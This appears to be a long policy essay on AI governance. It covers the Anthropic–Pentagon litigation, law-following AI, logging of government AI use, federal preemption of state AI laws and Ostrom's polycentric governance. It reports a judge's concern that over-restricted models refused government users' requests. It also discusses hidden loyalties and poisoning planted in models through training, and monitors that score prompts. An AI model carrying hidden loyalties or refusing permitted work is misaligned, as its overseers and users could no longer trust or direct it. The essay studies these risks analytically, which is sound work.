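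In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, because it did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority held that the department had ample support for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

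The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good reasons or bad, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being able and willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

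The two courts also saw the facts differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot observe, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A well-known refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the overseas operation. By summer the department's argument rested on the risk that Anthropic would poison a future version. Lin saw no evidence that it would, but nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). This is the hidden-loyalty problem from a buyer's perspective. The same argument would apply to every other supplier, and the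 government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the case was still open and the exclusion under the 2018 Act was in force.

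### A supplier as a check on government

Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits once the department had the model. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so officials could have broken the contract without the company knowing. Its real power was to refuse to sign a contract that allowed the two uses.

A company's power to check a government by refusing work shrinks when other companies sell similar systems. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If five companies could do the work, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, there would be only a 33% chance that all five refused, and the government needs just one to agree. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a disloyal supplier, but it also helps a government with bad intentions get around an honest one.

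Hegseth's objection to unelected executives is a serious one, because voters cannot remove Amodei, and another company might impose limits that serve its investors or a foreign customer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written by a lawyer who supported the department in court, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department phone them for permission if it needed an exception during an operation, but no army could safely depend on a supplier answering the phone during a battle.

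The objection is weaker against a company that states its terms in advance and offers to leave if the buyer dislikes them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. An "all lawful uses" term also doesn't put elected legislators in charge if they have not yet written the relevant law. The executive would usually make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret. A statute on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would be better than either side's contract, because it would bind every supplier and agency and voters could change it. Until there is one, a supplier's refusal can at least draw public attention to the question.

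The September ruling also creates a problem for technical safeguards. Forethought considers software-enforced terms of service one of the more durable protections because a leader cannot remove them alone. Under the majority's reading, the better a supplier can enforce its limits, the more clearly it fits the definition of a supply chain risk. If the ruling survives, a company could lose a military contract for building such a safeguard into its model.

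### Teaching AI to refuse

If machines replace soldiers and officials, the machines could take over the duty to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposed designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they serve. Such agents might do better than the troops in Gwangju, since they would not fear a court martial. Thousands of copies would also respond the same way, which would solve the soldier's problem of not knowing whether others will refuse.

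Robots might all make the same mistake about whether an order is lawful. South Korea's constitution permits martial law in some circumstances, and its Constitutional Court took four months to decide that Yoon's decree was unlawful, whereas a robot at the Assembly gates would have had a few minutes. Narrow rules, such as a ban on using force to stop a legislature from meeting or a court from sitting, would be easier to apply and would cause fewer of the mistaken refusals that worried Katsas. Someone would still have to verify that the rules were in the model and that no hidden loyalty overrode them.

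The law also fails to prohibit some dangerous acts. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and management rejects further ethical limits because they would slow the work. If no statute forbids building a secret loyalty into the next model, these engineers will build it. The paper proposes a specific rule requiring AI systems used for AI research to refuse such requests. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law, so law-following AI protects a constitution best while other institutions can still defend it.

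### Who sees the logs and who gets the tools

Logs of government AI use could expose abuses that the AI fails to refuse. The version of Claude made for national security users already gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Keeping the scores from the company makes sense because they could reveal secret operations, but an inspector outside the chain of command could read them. The agency under inspection should not be able to edit the log or turn it off, and a second copy held by another branch of government would make tampering easier to notice. Logs would help much less against a coup that took only one night, because inspectors might not read them until it was over.

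Legislators and judges will also need capable AI of their own. A few overworked aides can't do a good job of searching millions of log entries for a committee or assessing the department's account of a model for a court. Capable AI would narrow the gap in ability that makes Rost's checks fail together. It should come from a different supplier than the executive's AI, to avoid shared faults.

Control over purchasing matters too. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to provide Claude to all three branches. When President Trump issued his order the following February, the agency immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform. Madison wanted each branch to have its own means of defence, which a legislature lacks if it relies on the executive to buy its AI. Congress and the courts could each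 hold their own contracts with at least two suppliers, paid for from their own budgets.

Giving governments early access to new models raises a similar problem. Before making its Mythos model available outside the company in April 2026, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Early access lets a government find dangerous abilities and repair weak computer systems before attackers can use the same model. But if only the executive receives it, the executive temporarily has the kind of exclusive access that makes a coup easier. A safer arrangement would give legislative staff and independent testers access at the same time, restrict the early period to testing and defence, and log every use. Widening access makes leaks more likely, so the legislature might begin with a small technical office whose staff have security clearances.

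## Dividing authority between states and the national government

Congress and the courts could each have their own AI suppliers and still fall under the control of one party. The states are a further safeguard in Madison's compound republic because they elect their own governments and run their own courts. California, New York and Illinois have used that independence to pass laws on frontier AI. The Trump administration has spent a year seeking preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

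### Two ways a federation can fail

*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) argues that every federation faces two dangers. The national government may overwhelm its members, or the members may undermine the union by free-riding, which means sharing a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. The United States faced free-riding first, when Congress asked the states for money under the Articles of Confederation and many paid late or not at all. Russia has faced both dangers. Several regions withheld taxes from Moscow in the 1990s, and after 2000 Vladimir Putin brought the regions under his control and for some years in effect chose their governors.

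De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, argue that easing either of two dangers, states shirking and the national government overreaching, makes the other worse. A national government strong enough to make every state pay its share may also be strong enough to take over the states' own work.

A written list of each level's powers isn't enough to keep either level within them, for the reason Madison gave about parchment barriers. In de Figueiredo's (2005) version of the theory, a federation survives only if both the centre and the states have an incentive to keep their side of the bargain. National officials who overreach may face resistance from many states at once, just as Weingast's ruler may face citizens who resist together.

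### Matching authority to the reach of a rule

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates proposed a way to decide which level of government should hold a power. His theory, which *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises, weighs two kinds of waste. A national government tends to provide the same thing everywhere, although people in different places want different things. Local governments can suit local tastes but neglect the benefits and costs that spill across their borders. Where nothing spills over, local provision is better. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* gives the practical rule that a service belongs to the lowest level of government whose territory covers both its benefits and costs.

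By that rule, a town can decide whether its library uses a chatbot. A requirement that stops a frontier model from helping someone start a pandemic protects people in every state and in other countries, so it should be set at the national level or higher.

Suppose a safety rule costs the state that adopts it $1 billion and prevents $5 billion in expected harm nationwide. A state that receives 12% of that benefit, roughly California's share of the US population, gains $0.6 billion. Adopting the rule therefore leaves the state $0.4 billion worse off, although the nation as a whole gains $4 billion. A state government that cared only about its own residents would not adopt the rule.

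The state would need 20% of the savings to break even. California, New York and Illinois together have about 21% of the population, so as a group they would come out slightly ahead if one rule for all three still cost $1 billion. Each would gain more if the other two paid for the rule.

The result also depends on who bears the cost. A developer that follows the rule everywhere will pass much of the cost to customers and shareholders in other states. If the adopting state bears only 12% of the cost, it pays $0.12 billion for its $0.6 billion of savings, and its interest matches the nation's. But a state with many AI users and few developers might adopt a bad rule because most of the cost falls elsewhere.

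| Rule | National cost | National savings | State's share of cost | State's share of savings | State's net gain | Nation's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rule, state pays for everything | $1bn | $5bn | 100% | 12% | −$0.4bn | $4bn |
| Good rule, cost spread across the country | $1bn | $5bn | 12% | 12% | $0.48bn | $4bn |
| Bad rule, cost falls mostly elsewhere | $3bn | $1bn | 2% | 12% | $0.06bn | −$2bn |

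States can therefore regulate too much as well as too little. Large spillovers also do not always favour central government. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that if local governments would spend more on a public good than the central government would, larger spillovers can narrow the central government's advantage, because more people benefit from what the local governments provide. Similarly, when several states regulate frontier AI and Congress does not, the further the benefits of California's law spread, the more people in states without such a law gain from it.

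Oates's rule also mostly assumes that officials want what is best for the public. Weingast, in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, pays more attention to what officials want for themselves. He argues that central governments in developing countries have an incentive to centralise because doing so gives them more discretion over who benefits from policy.

### How one large state can set the national rule

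A state's law can change what companies do outside its borders. Car emissions are the standard precedent. Federal law lets California set stricter limits than the national ones if it obtains a federal waiver, and other states may adopt California's limits. Carmakers often found it cheaper to build one cleaner car than two versions. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect".

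An AI developer might make the same calculation. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year in the United States, 12% of it in California. A new Californian rule would cost $100 million a year to follow nationwide, a separate model for Californians would cost $300 million a year, and leaving California would cost $1.2 billion a year in revenue. The cheapest option is to follow the rule nationwide. If a state with 0.5% of the market adopted the same rule instead, leaving would cost only $50 million a year, so the company might well do so.

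The effect is probably stronger for frontier AI than for cars, because training is expensive and one model usually serves everyone. One sign of this is a federal order of 12 June 2026, in which the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) explains that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. The effect is weaker where a company can switch off a feature for customers in one state.

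California has also had influence because lawmakers elsewhere copied its wording. Charlie Bullock describes the transparency rules in New York and Illinois as substantially identical to California's, and a federal draft of June 2026 copied some of them almost word for word. Copying spares other legislatures much of the work. The market effect is harder to defend democratically than copying, since Texans may have to live with a Californian rule even though they have no vote in California.

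### A year of attempts at preemption

California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, describe each new model and report critical safety incidents, but little else. Charlie Bullock notes that xAI complies by publishing a cursory framework in general terms. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives a state agency some power to write detailed rules. Of the three states' laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

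The first federal attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Several more attempts followed, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes where they stood at the end of November.

| Date | Measure | Main effect | Status on 29 November 2026 |
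|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | The task force has yet to win a ruling against a state AI law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
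| 14 May 2026 | Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act | Relies on duties to give people notice, with fewer on safety and testing | Signed into law |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Asserts that federal law implicitly displaces laws like Colorado's where they conflict | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sets federal duties for frontier developers and bars new state duties in three areas | The House has not passed it |
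| 19 November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan's revised summary of the bill | Replaces that bar with floor preemption | Full text unpublished |

None of the executive measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois therefore stand unless a court rules against them or Congress passes a bill preempting them.

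Federal pressure may still work without a court victory. Both xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's 2024 law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. But Colorado had already postponed the law once, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. The White House has also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The threat to withhold broadband money resembles the discretion over benefits that Weingast described, although he was writing about much poorer countries.

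In a joint letter on 16 June, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to drop preemption from a draft federal bill. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A protest from both parties is more likely to deter a national government than one from its opponents alone.

### From a ceiling to a floor

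That draft was the Great American AI Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. For three years it would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Charlie Bullock expects that courts would have judged state laws by their effect as well as their wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. On that reading, the draft would have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced laws in Idaho and elsewhere on chatbots for children, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model.

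The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced seven weeks later, is much narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. This is close to the one-for-one exchange of state rules for federal ones that Charlie Bullock had called a reasonable compromise. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

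The federal duties would increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue that spend at least $1 billion on AI development would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

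The floor preemption that Trahan proposed in November would override state laws weaker than the federal rules and leave more protective ones in place. It would address both of the dangers de Figueiredo and Weingast identify better than a ceiling on state rules would, because no state could free-ride by requiring less of developers and the national government could not cancel a stricter state rule. A state could still adopt a strict but wasteful rule at other states' expense.

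A federal floor also requires someone to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer will not always be obvious. If a state made developers publish test results that federal rules let them redact for security, the public would learn more about the danger, but so might an attacker. If the Commerce Department made the decision, the national government would be judging the limits of its own power. California's waivers to set stricter car emissions rules show the risk, since Congress and President Trump cancelled three of them in June 2025. A court would be a safer judge, especially if the state's law stayed in force until the court ruled.

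The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that stricter rules would have to survive a presidential veto. Tsebelis's theory predicts that so many veto players will tend to keep existing law in place, which here leaves the states free to act.

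### What a single national rule would save

Industry's main argument for preemption is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a November 2025 estimate by CCIA, a trade association, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output.

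CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies that sell software in every state have reason to worry about that volume, but only a few of those laws concern frontier developers. The three main frontier laws are so similar that a company could probably reuse most of its paperwork. The cost argument is stronger for ordinary businesses facing different state rules on chatbots or hiring software, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place.

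Expertise is a better argument for federal authority. The Illinois law requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it gives no agency explicit power to write such standards for frontier AI. Charlie Bullock also warns that developers would pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. A federal department with long experience of writing technical rules could license auditors, set minimum standards and forbid conflicts of interest. Hiring and training people for this would take years, which is a reason to start before an emergency.

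But a department can have the expertise and choose not to use it. Charlie Bullock observes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules, receives the incident reports and licenses the auditors, so one appointment could weaken all three safeguards.

National security is the strongest reason for federal power. A state cannot control exports or run an intelligence service, and a state that decided alone how to handle a stolen model would be deciding for the whole country. Without a proper federal law, Commerce had to improvise the Fable order from export controls that nobody designed for AI, and Anthropic got no due process. This supports giving the federal government new powers, but it only weakly supports taking powers from the states, because Commerce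 could halt a dangerous model even if Illinois also required an audit.

### What the states add

States can try out rules before the whole country adopts them, an idea Oates discusses as "laboratory federalism" in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999). In frontier AI, for example, California wrote transparency rules that other legislators copied, Illinois added audits, and Virginia ordered a study of whether independent verification is feasible. The federal bill combines transparency with both audits and independent verification.

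State experiments with AI laws can show whether companies comply, what an audit costs and whether anyone reads the reports. They are unlikely to show whether a law prevents catastrophes, which are too rare for a comparison between states. The California effect also makes comparison harder, because if developers follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, no state is left unaffected by it to compare against.

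State authority also protects against federal inaction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the federal regulator ignores a real danger, because of industry capture or other priorities, and that each of three large states independently has a 50% chance of acting. If federal law prevents the states from acting, the danger goes unaddressed 30% of the time. If they are free to act, this falls to just under 4%. The real benefit would be smaller, since the same lobbyists work in every capital and a state can impose only a partial remedy. But states sometimes act despite lobbying, as when Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it.

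Charlie Bullock objects to broad preemption mainly because it would block laws that states have not written yet. Passing AI legislation is much harder for Congress than for the states, so a federal rule that was adequate in 2026 might remain the only rule years later, when models are far more capable. The three-year limit in the June draft reduced this risk but did not remove it, because AI can change a great deal in three years.

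State laws on AI developers offer much weaker protection against a president who uses AI to seize power. They do not govern what the armed forces do with a model, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes lawful federal activity. In that situation the states' older powers would matter more, above all their control of elections and of their own police.

### Which powers suit which level

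Oates's rule and the need for insurance together suggest the following division.

| Power | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering an emergency stop | National | The harm crosses state borders, and the evidence may be secret |
| Protecting weights and controlling exports | National | One stolen copy endangers every state |
| Licensing auditors and setting test standards | National | Few people have the expertise |
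| Requiring safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | National floor, with stricter state rules allowed | States cannot free-ride, and a weak federal rule does not bind them |
| Receiving reports and suing developers that break the rules | Both | State lawyers can act when federal ones will not |
| Governing use in schools, policing and state agencies | State | Most effects are local, and communities want different things |
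| Hearing ordinary claims for damages | Mainly state | State courts already do this work |

The FRONTIER Act would let states share in enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports, and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A state could therefore act on a breach that the federal government chose to overlook.

The bill would give only the secretary of commerce the power to stop a model. The secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full written finding, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in federal court, and Congress would receive a copy. These are good protections against a needless stop, but they don't address the possibility that the secretary ignores an auditor's warning.

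Congress could let any three state attorneys general who receive the reports require the secretary to decide in writing, within a week, whether to stop a model. They could also ask a federal court to review a refusal. Letting every state halt a model by itself would be a poor remedy, because if each of fifty states independently misjudged 10% of safe models, at least one would stop a safe model 99.5% of the time.

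## Ostrom's polycentric governance and the conditions it needs

State and federal officials share the oversight of frontier AI with nonprofits that investigate accidents, public institutes that study what new models can do, and rival companies that have tested each other's systems. Supporters of polycentric governance think a mixture like this can work better than a single authority. Their best evidence comes from wells, fisheries, forests and police forces, where researchers can compare many cases.

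### How a polycentric system is meant to work

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics and was married to Vincent Ostrom, began by studying a water shortage. Cities, water companies and oil companies were pumping the West Basin, an underground reservoir on the Los Angeles County coast, faster than it could refill, and seawater was seeping in. Each of them gained by pumping more, and none could save the basin alone.

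The pumpers formed a private association that met monthly and gave them shared facts about the basin. They went to court to settle how much each could pump. Then they persuaded the legislature and local voters to create a public district that could charge pumpers and use the money to refill the basin. No single body was in charge, and each handled a part of the problem that the others could not.

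A polycentric system is supposed to improve as its centres copy what works elsewhere and compete for residents or customers. A small town, for example, can buy a service from a larger neighbour and change supplier if it is dissatisfied. Centres can take disputes to a court or another body that they all accept. Agencies that ignore one another can do none of this, so they form a fragmented system rather than a polycentric one.

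Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, also count the ease with which new centres can enter and old ones can leave among the features of a polycentric system. Some scholars include effective coordination in the definition, which makes it true by definition that polycentric systems coordinate well. Others treat effective coordination as something to test.

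### Small police forces and large ones

In the 1970s many reformers wanted to merge America's small police forces into large ones. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this idea by comparing similar neighbourhoods served by small local forces and by big-city departments. They studied Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The researchers found no case in which the large department did better across the various measures. In the Chicago study, the city spent about 14 times as much on policing its neighbourhoods as two poor suburbs spent on theirs, for broadly similar results.

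A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. Areas with many separate departments were more efficient at direct services such as patrols, but efficiency was also higher where only a few organisations ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. For AI, this suggests that a country might want many independent evaluators but only one or two secure facilities where they can all examine model weights.

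Governments later tried to build on these findings by widely adopting community policing, but *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that the approach was generally ineffective and in many ways unsustainable. It attributes this to the strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. A local force can keep its name and its own chief but stop serving local people if its money and priorities come from elsewhere.

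The police studies also measured routine services, which residents use often enough to judge. Surveying the public would not show how well an AI safety regulator prevents catastrophes.

### Eight principles for sharing a resource

Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is about common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests. People are hard to keep out of these resources, and whatever one person takes, others can't use. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders would ruin a shared pasture, because each gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Many people concluded that only private ownership or government control could save such resources. Ostrom pointed out that Hardin's pasture had no rules, while many real communities had made their own and kept their fisheries or irrigation canals going for generations. She identified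 eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that had tested Ostrom's design principles. The studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Most of the criticism came from nine theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33. The review also coded 77 cases, recording where possible whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. It split each of three principles into two.

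| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
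| 4a. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties depend on the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Government accepts the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems have several nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

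Accountable monitors have the strongest association with success. Nesting, the principle closest to polycentric governance, has the weakest association, which falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The evidence that communities can govern themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence that nesting many centres of decision-making helps them do it.

None of these figures proves that a principle causes success. Researchers chose which cases to study, and many of the cases lack information on some of the principles. Outcomes can also influence whether a community adopts a principle. One study of 95 Indian forests found that forests in poor condition were more likely to have guards, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage.

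### Rivers with many authorities

Research on rivers comes closer to testing polycentric governance as a whole. *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity* compared 29 river basins in richer and poorer countries and found better performance where power was distributed and coordination was effective. *Comparative case study analysis*, by Pahl-Wostl, Basurto and Villamayor-Tomas, describes a 2014 follow-up in which Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper sorted water authorities by the same two features.

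| | Effective coordination | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **Power distributed** | Polycentric | Fragmented |
| **Power concentrated** | Centralised and coordinated | Centralised, with officials serving themselves |

The polycentric regimes were the most able to adapt to climate change. A government that breaks up a central authority without setting up any coordination may end up with a fragmented regime rather than a polycentric one.

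A newer study is less favourable to any one design. In *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts*, Bilalova, Jager and colleagues (2025) examined 41 cases of polluted rivers or overused groundwater and found three combinations of conditions associated with success. The most common joined decentralisation with coordination, flexible use of knowledge, a good fit between the institutions and the water system, and enough money and skilled staff. Another combined centralised authority with enough resources and worked for pollution, although only two cases followed it. One of these was in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, where the main problem was municipal sewage and the solution was to build treatment plants.

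All three successful combinations included adequate resources, and almost all the failures lacked them. A dozen AI oversight bodies that cannot afford engineers who understand the models will probably do worse than one that can. The Tlaxcala case also suggests that a well-understood danger with a known remedy, such as poor physical security at a data centre, may not need many oversight bodies experimenting with different answers.

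Knieper and Pahl-Wostl, in *A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance*, found that polycentric governance, high incomes and low corruption were together enough for good water management. Yet the rivers' health seemed to depend mainly on how heavily people used them. If AI is similar, the number of dangerous systems that companies build may matter more than how well anyone oversees each one.

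### How polycentric systems decay

Baldwin and colleagues reviewed the empirical literature on polycentric governance and found that most studies covered two years or less. The common claim that polycentric systems adapt well over time remains mostly untested. The review found ample support for both the good and the bad effects that theorists expect, but little to explain why polycentric governance works in one place and fails in another.

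Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel argue that polycentric systems can decay without an outside shock. Groups with more money and staff can take part in more forums, win small advantages in each, and use those to win larger ones. Centres adjust to one another in small steps, so they may never make the large changes that some problems need. As the system grows more complicated, citizens lose track of who is responsible for what, while professional lobbyists do not. Morrison et al. (2017) make a related criticism, that theories of polycentric governance often leave out differences in power. Their example is REDD+, an international programme to protect forests. Scholars generally regard it as polycentric, but it operates within established hierarchies of central control and state ownership of land.

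Two American water systems show how far results can differ under the same federal structure. In 1997, New York City agreed to pay upstream towns and farmers to keep its water clean at the source. In Flint, Michigan, a state-appointed manager switched the city to river water in 2014, and the state regulator did not require treatment to stop the water corroding lead pipes. The federal environmental agency had the power to intervene but did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. The city, the state and the federal agency all had some authority over the water, but the manager had displaced the elected council, the body closest to the people drinking it.

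Frontier AI already has some of the conditions for this kind of decay. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can send lawyers to Brussels, Washington and every state capital in the same week, while a small nonprofit evaluator has to choose one of them.

### The bodies that now oversee frontier AI

The present system has several kinds of centre, with very different powers.

| Centre | What it can do | What it depends on |
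|---|---|---|
| Developers | Train, test, release or withhold models | Investors, customers and computing power |
| Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Test models and develop methods of evaluation | Access, which developers mostly give by agreement |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Test models, investigate incidents and publish findings | Access, funding and the cooperation of developers' staff |
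| Regulators, such as the European Commission and the state of California | Require information and seek or impose penalties | Legislation, expert staff and accurate reports from developers |
| Courts | Settle disputes and block unlawful orders | Somebody bringing a case |

Most of the links between these bodies run through the developers. Evaluators see a model because its developer lets them, and regulators read reports that the developer wrote. If a developer reduces access, several overseers may lose sight of the same model at once, a common-cause failure.

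Some organizations of equal standing do cooperate. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found. Several leading developers share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and government institutes have had an international network since 2024. These arrangements are voluntary, and none gives its members a way to settle a serious dispute. The result is somewhere between polycentric and fragmented governance, probably closer to fragmented.

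### Testing frontier AI against the eight principles

**Boundaries.** A court could list everyone entitled to pump water from the West Basin. Regulators can similarly identify today's frontier developers by how much computing power they use and how much money they spend. But the list will grow as computing costs fall, and once a developer publishes its weights, nobody can list everyone who holds them. Some critics of Ostrom argue that boundaries can be looser. In the African Sahel, for example, groups of herders negotiate access to overlapping zones between their lands. AI rules could likewise have an outer tier for companies approaching the frontier, which would have lighter duties to report what they are training.

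**Fit and fairness.** In the Peruvian irrigation system of Huaynacotas, farmers contribute to maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate. A levy on developers in proportion to their computing power would follow the same principle. Rules also have to suit the activity. The Nepalese municipality of Dhulikhel banned villagers from taking anything from a forest, even fallen twigs and leaf litter. Very few people complied, and they kept overusing the forest. An AI rule that treated a harmless translation model like a system capable of designing weapons might lose support in the same way.

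One of Ostrom's conditions is that people affected by rules have a say in them. Nearly a thousand people and organisations, including developers, academics and campaign groups, took part in drafting the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. That is more participation than most AI rules allow, but people who take part may still have little influence. Cox and colleagues note that residents of one Tanzanian village belonged to the assembly that was supposed to manage their grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective. People in countries with no frontier developer and little diplomatic influence have even less say over AI.

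**Monitoring.** Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water their fields section by section, so everyone can see who is taking water. AI developers cannot see one another's work so easily. Outsiders can count chips and observe how much power a data centre uses, but they cannot tell from this whether a company is training a medical model or a cyberweapon.

AI auditors should answer to the public, even though Ostrom's fourth principle, read literally, would make them accountable to developers as the users of the resource. In Nepal's Jylachitti Forest, households hired two guards, paid them and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and overuse was becoming a problem. Accountability to users makes sense for a forest because the villagers who take wood from it would also suffer if it disappeared. With AI, the developer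 takes most of the profit while the public bears most of the risk.

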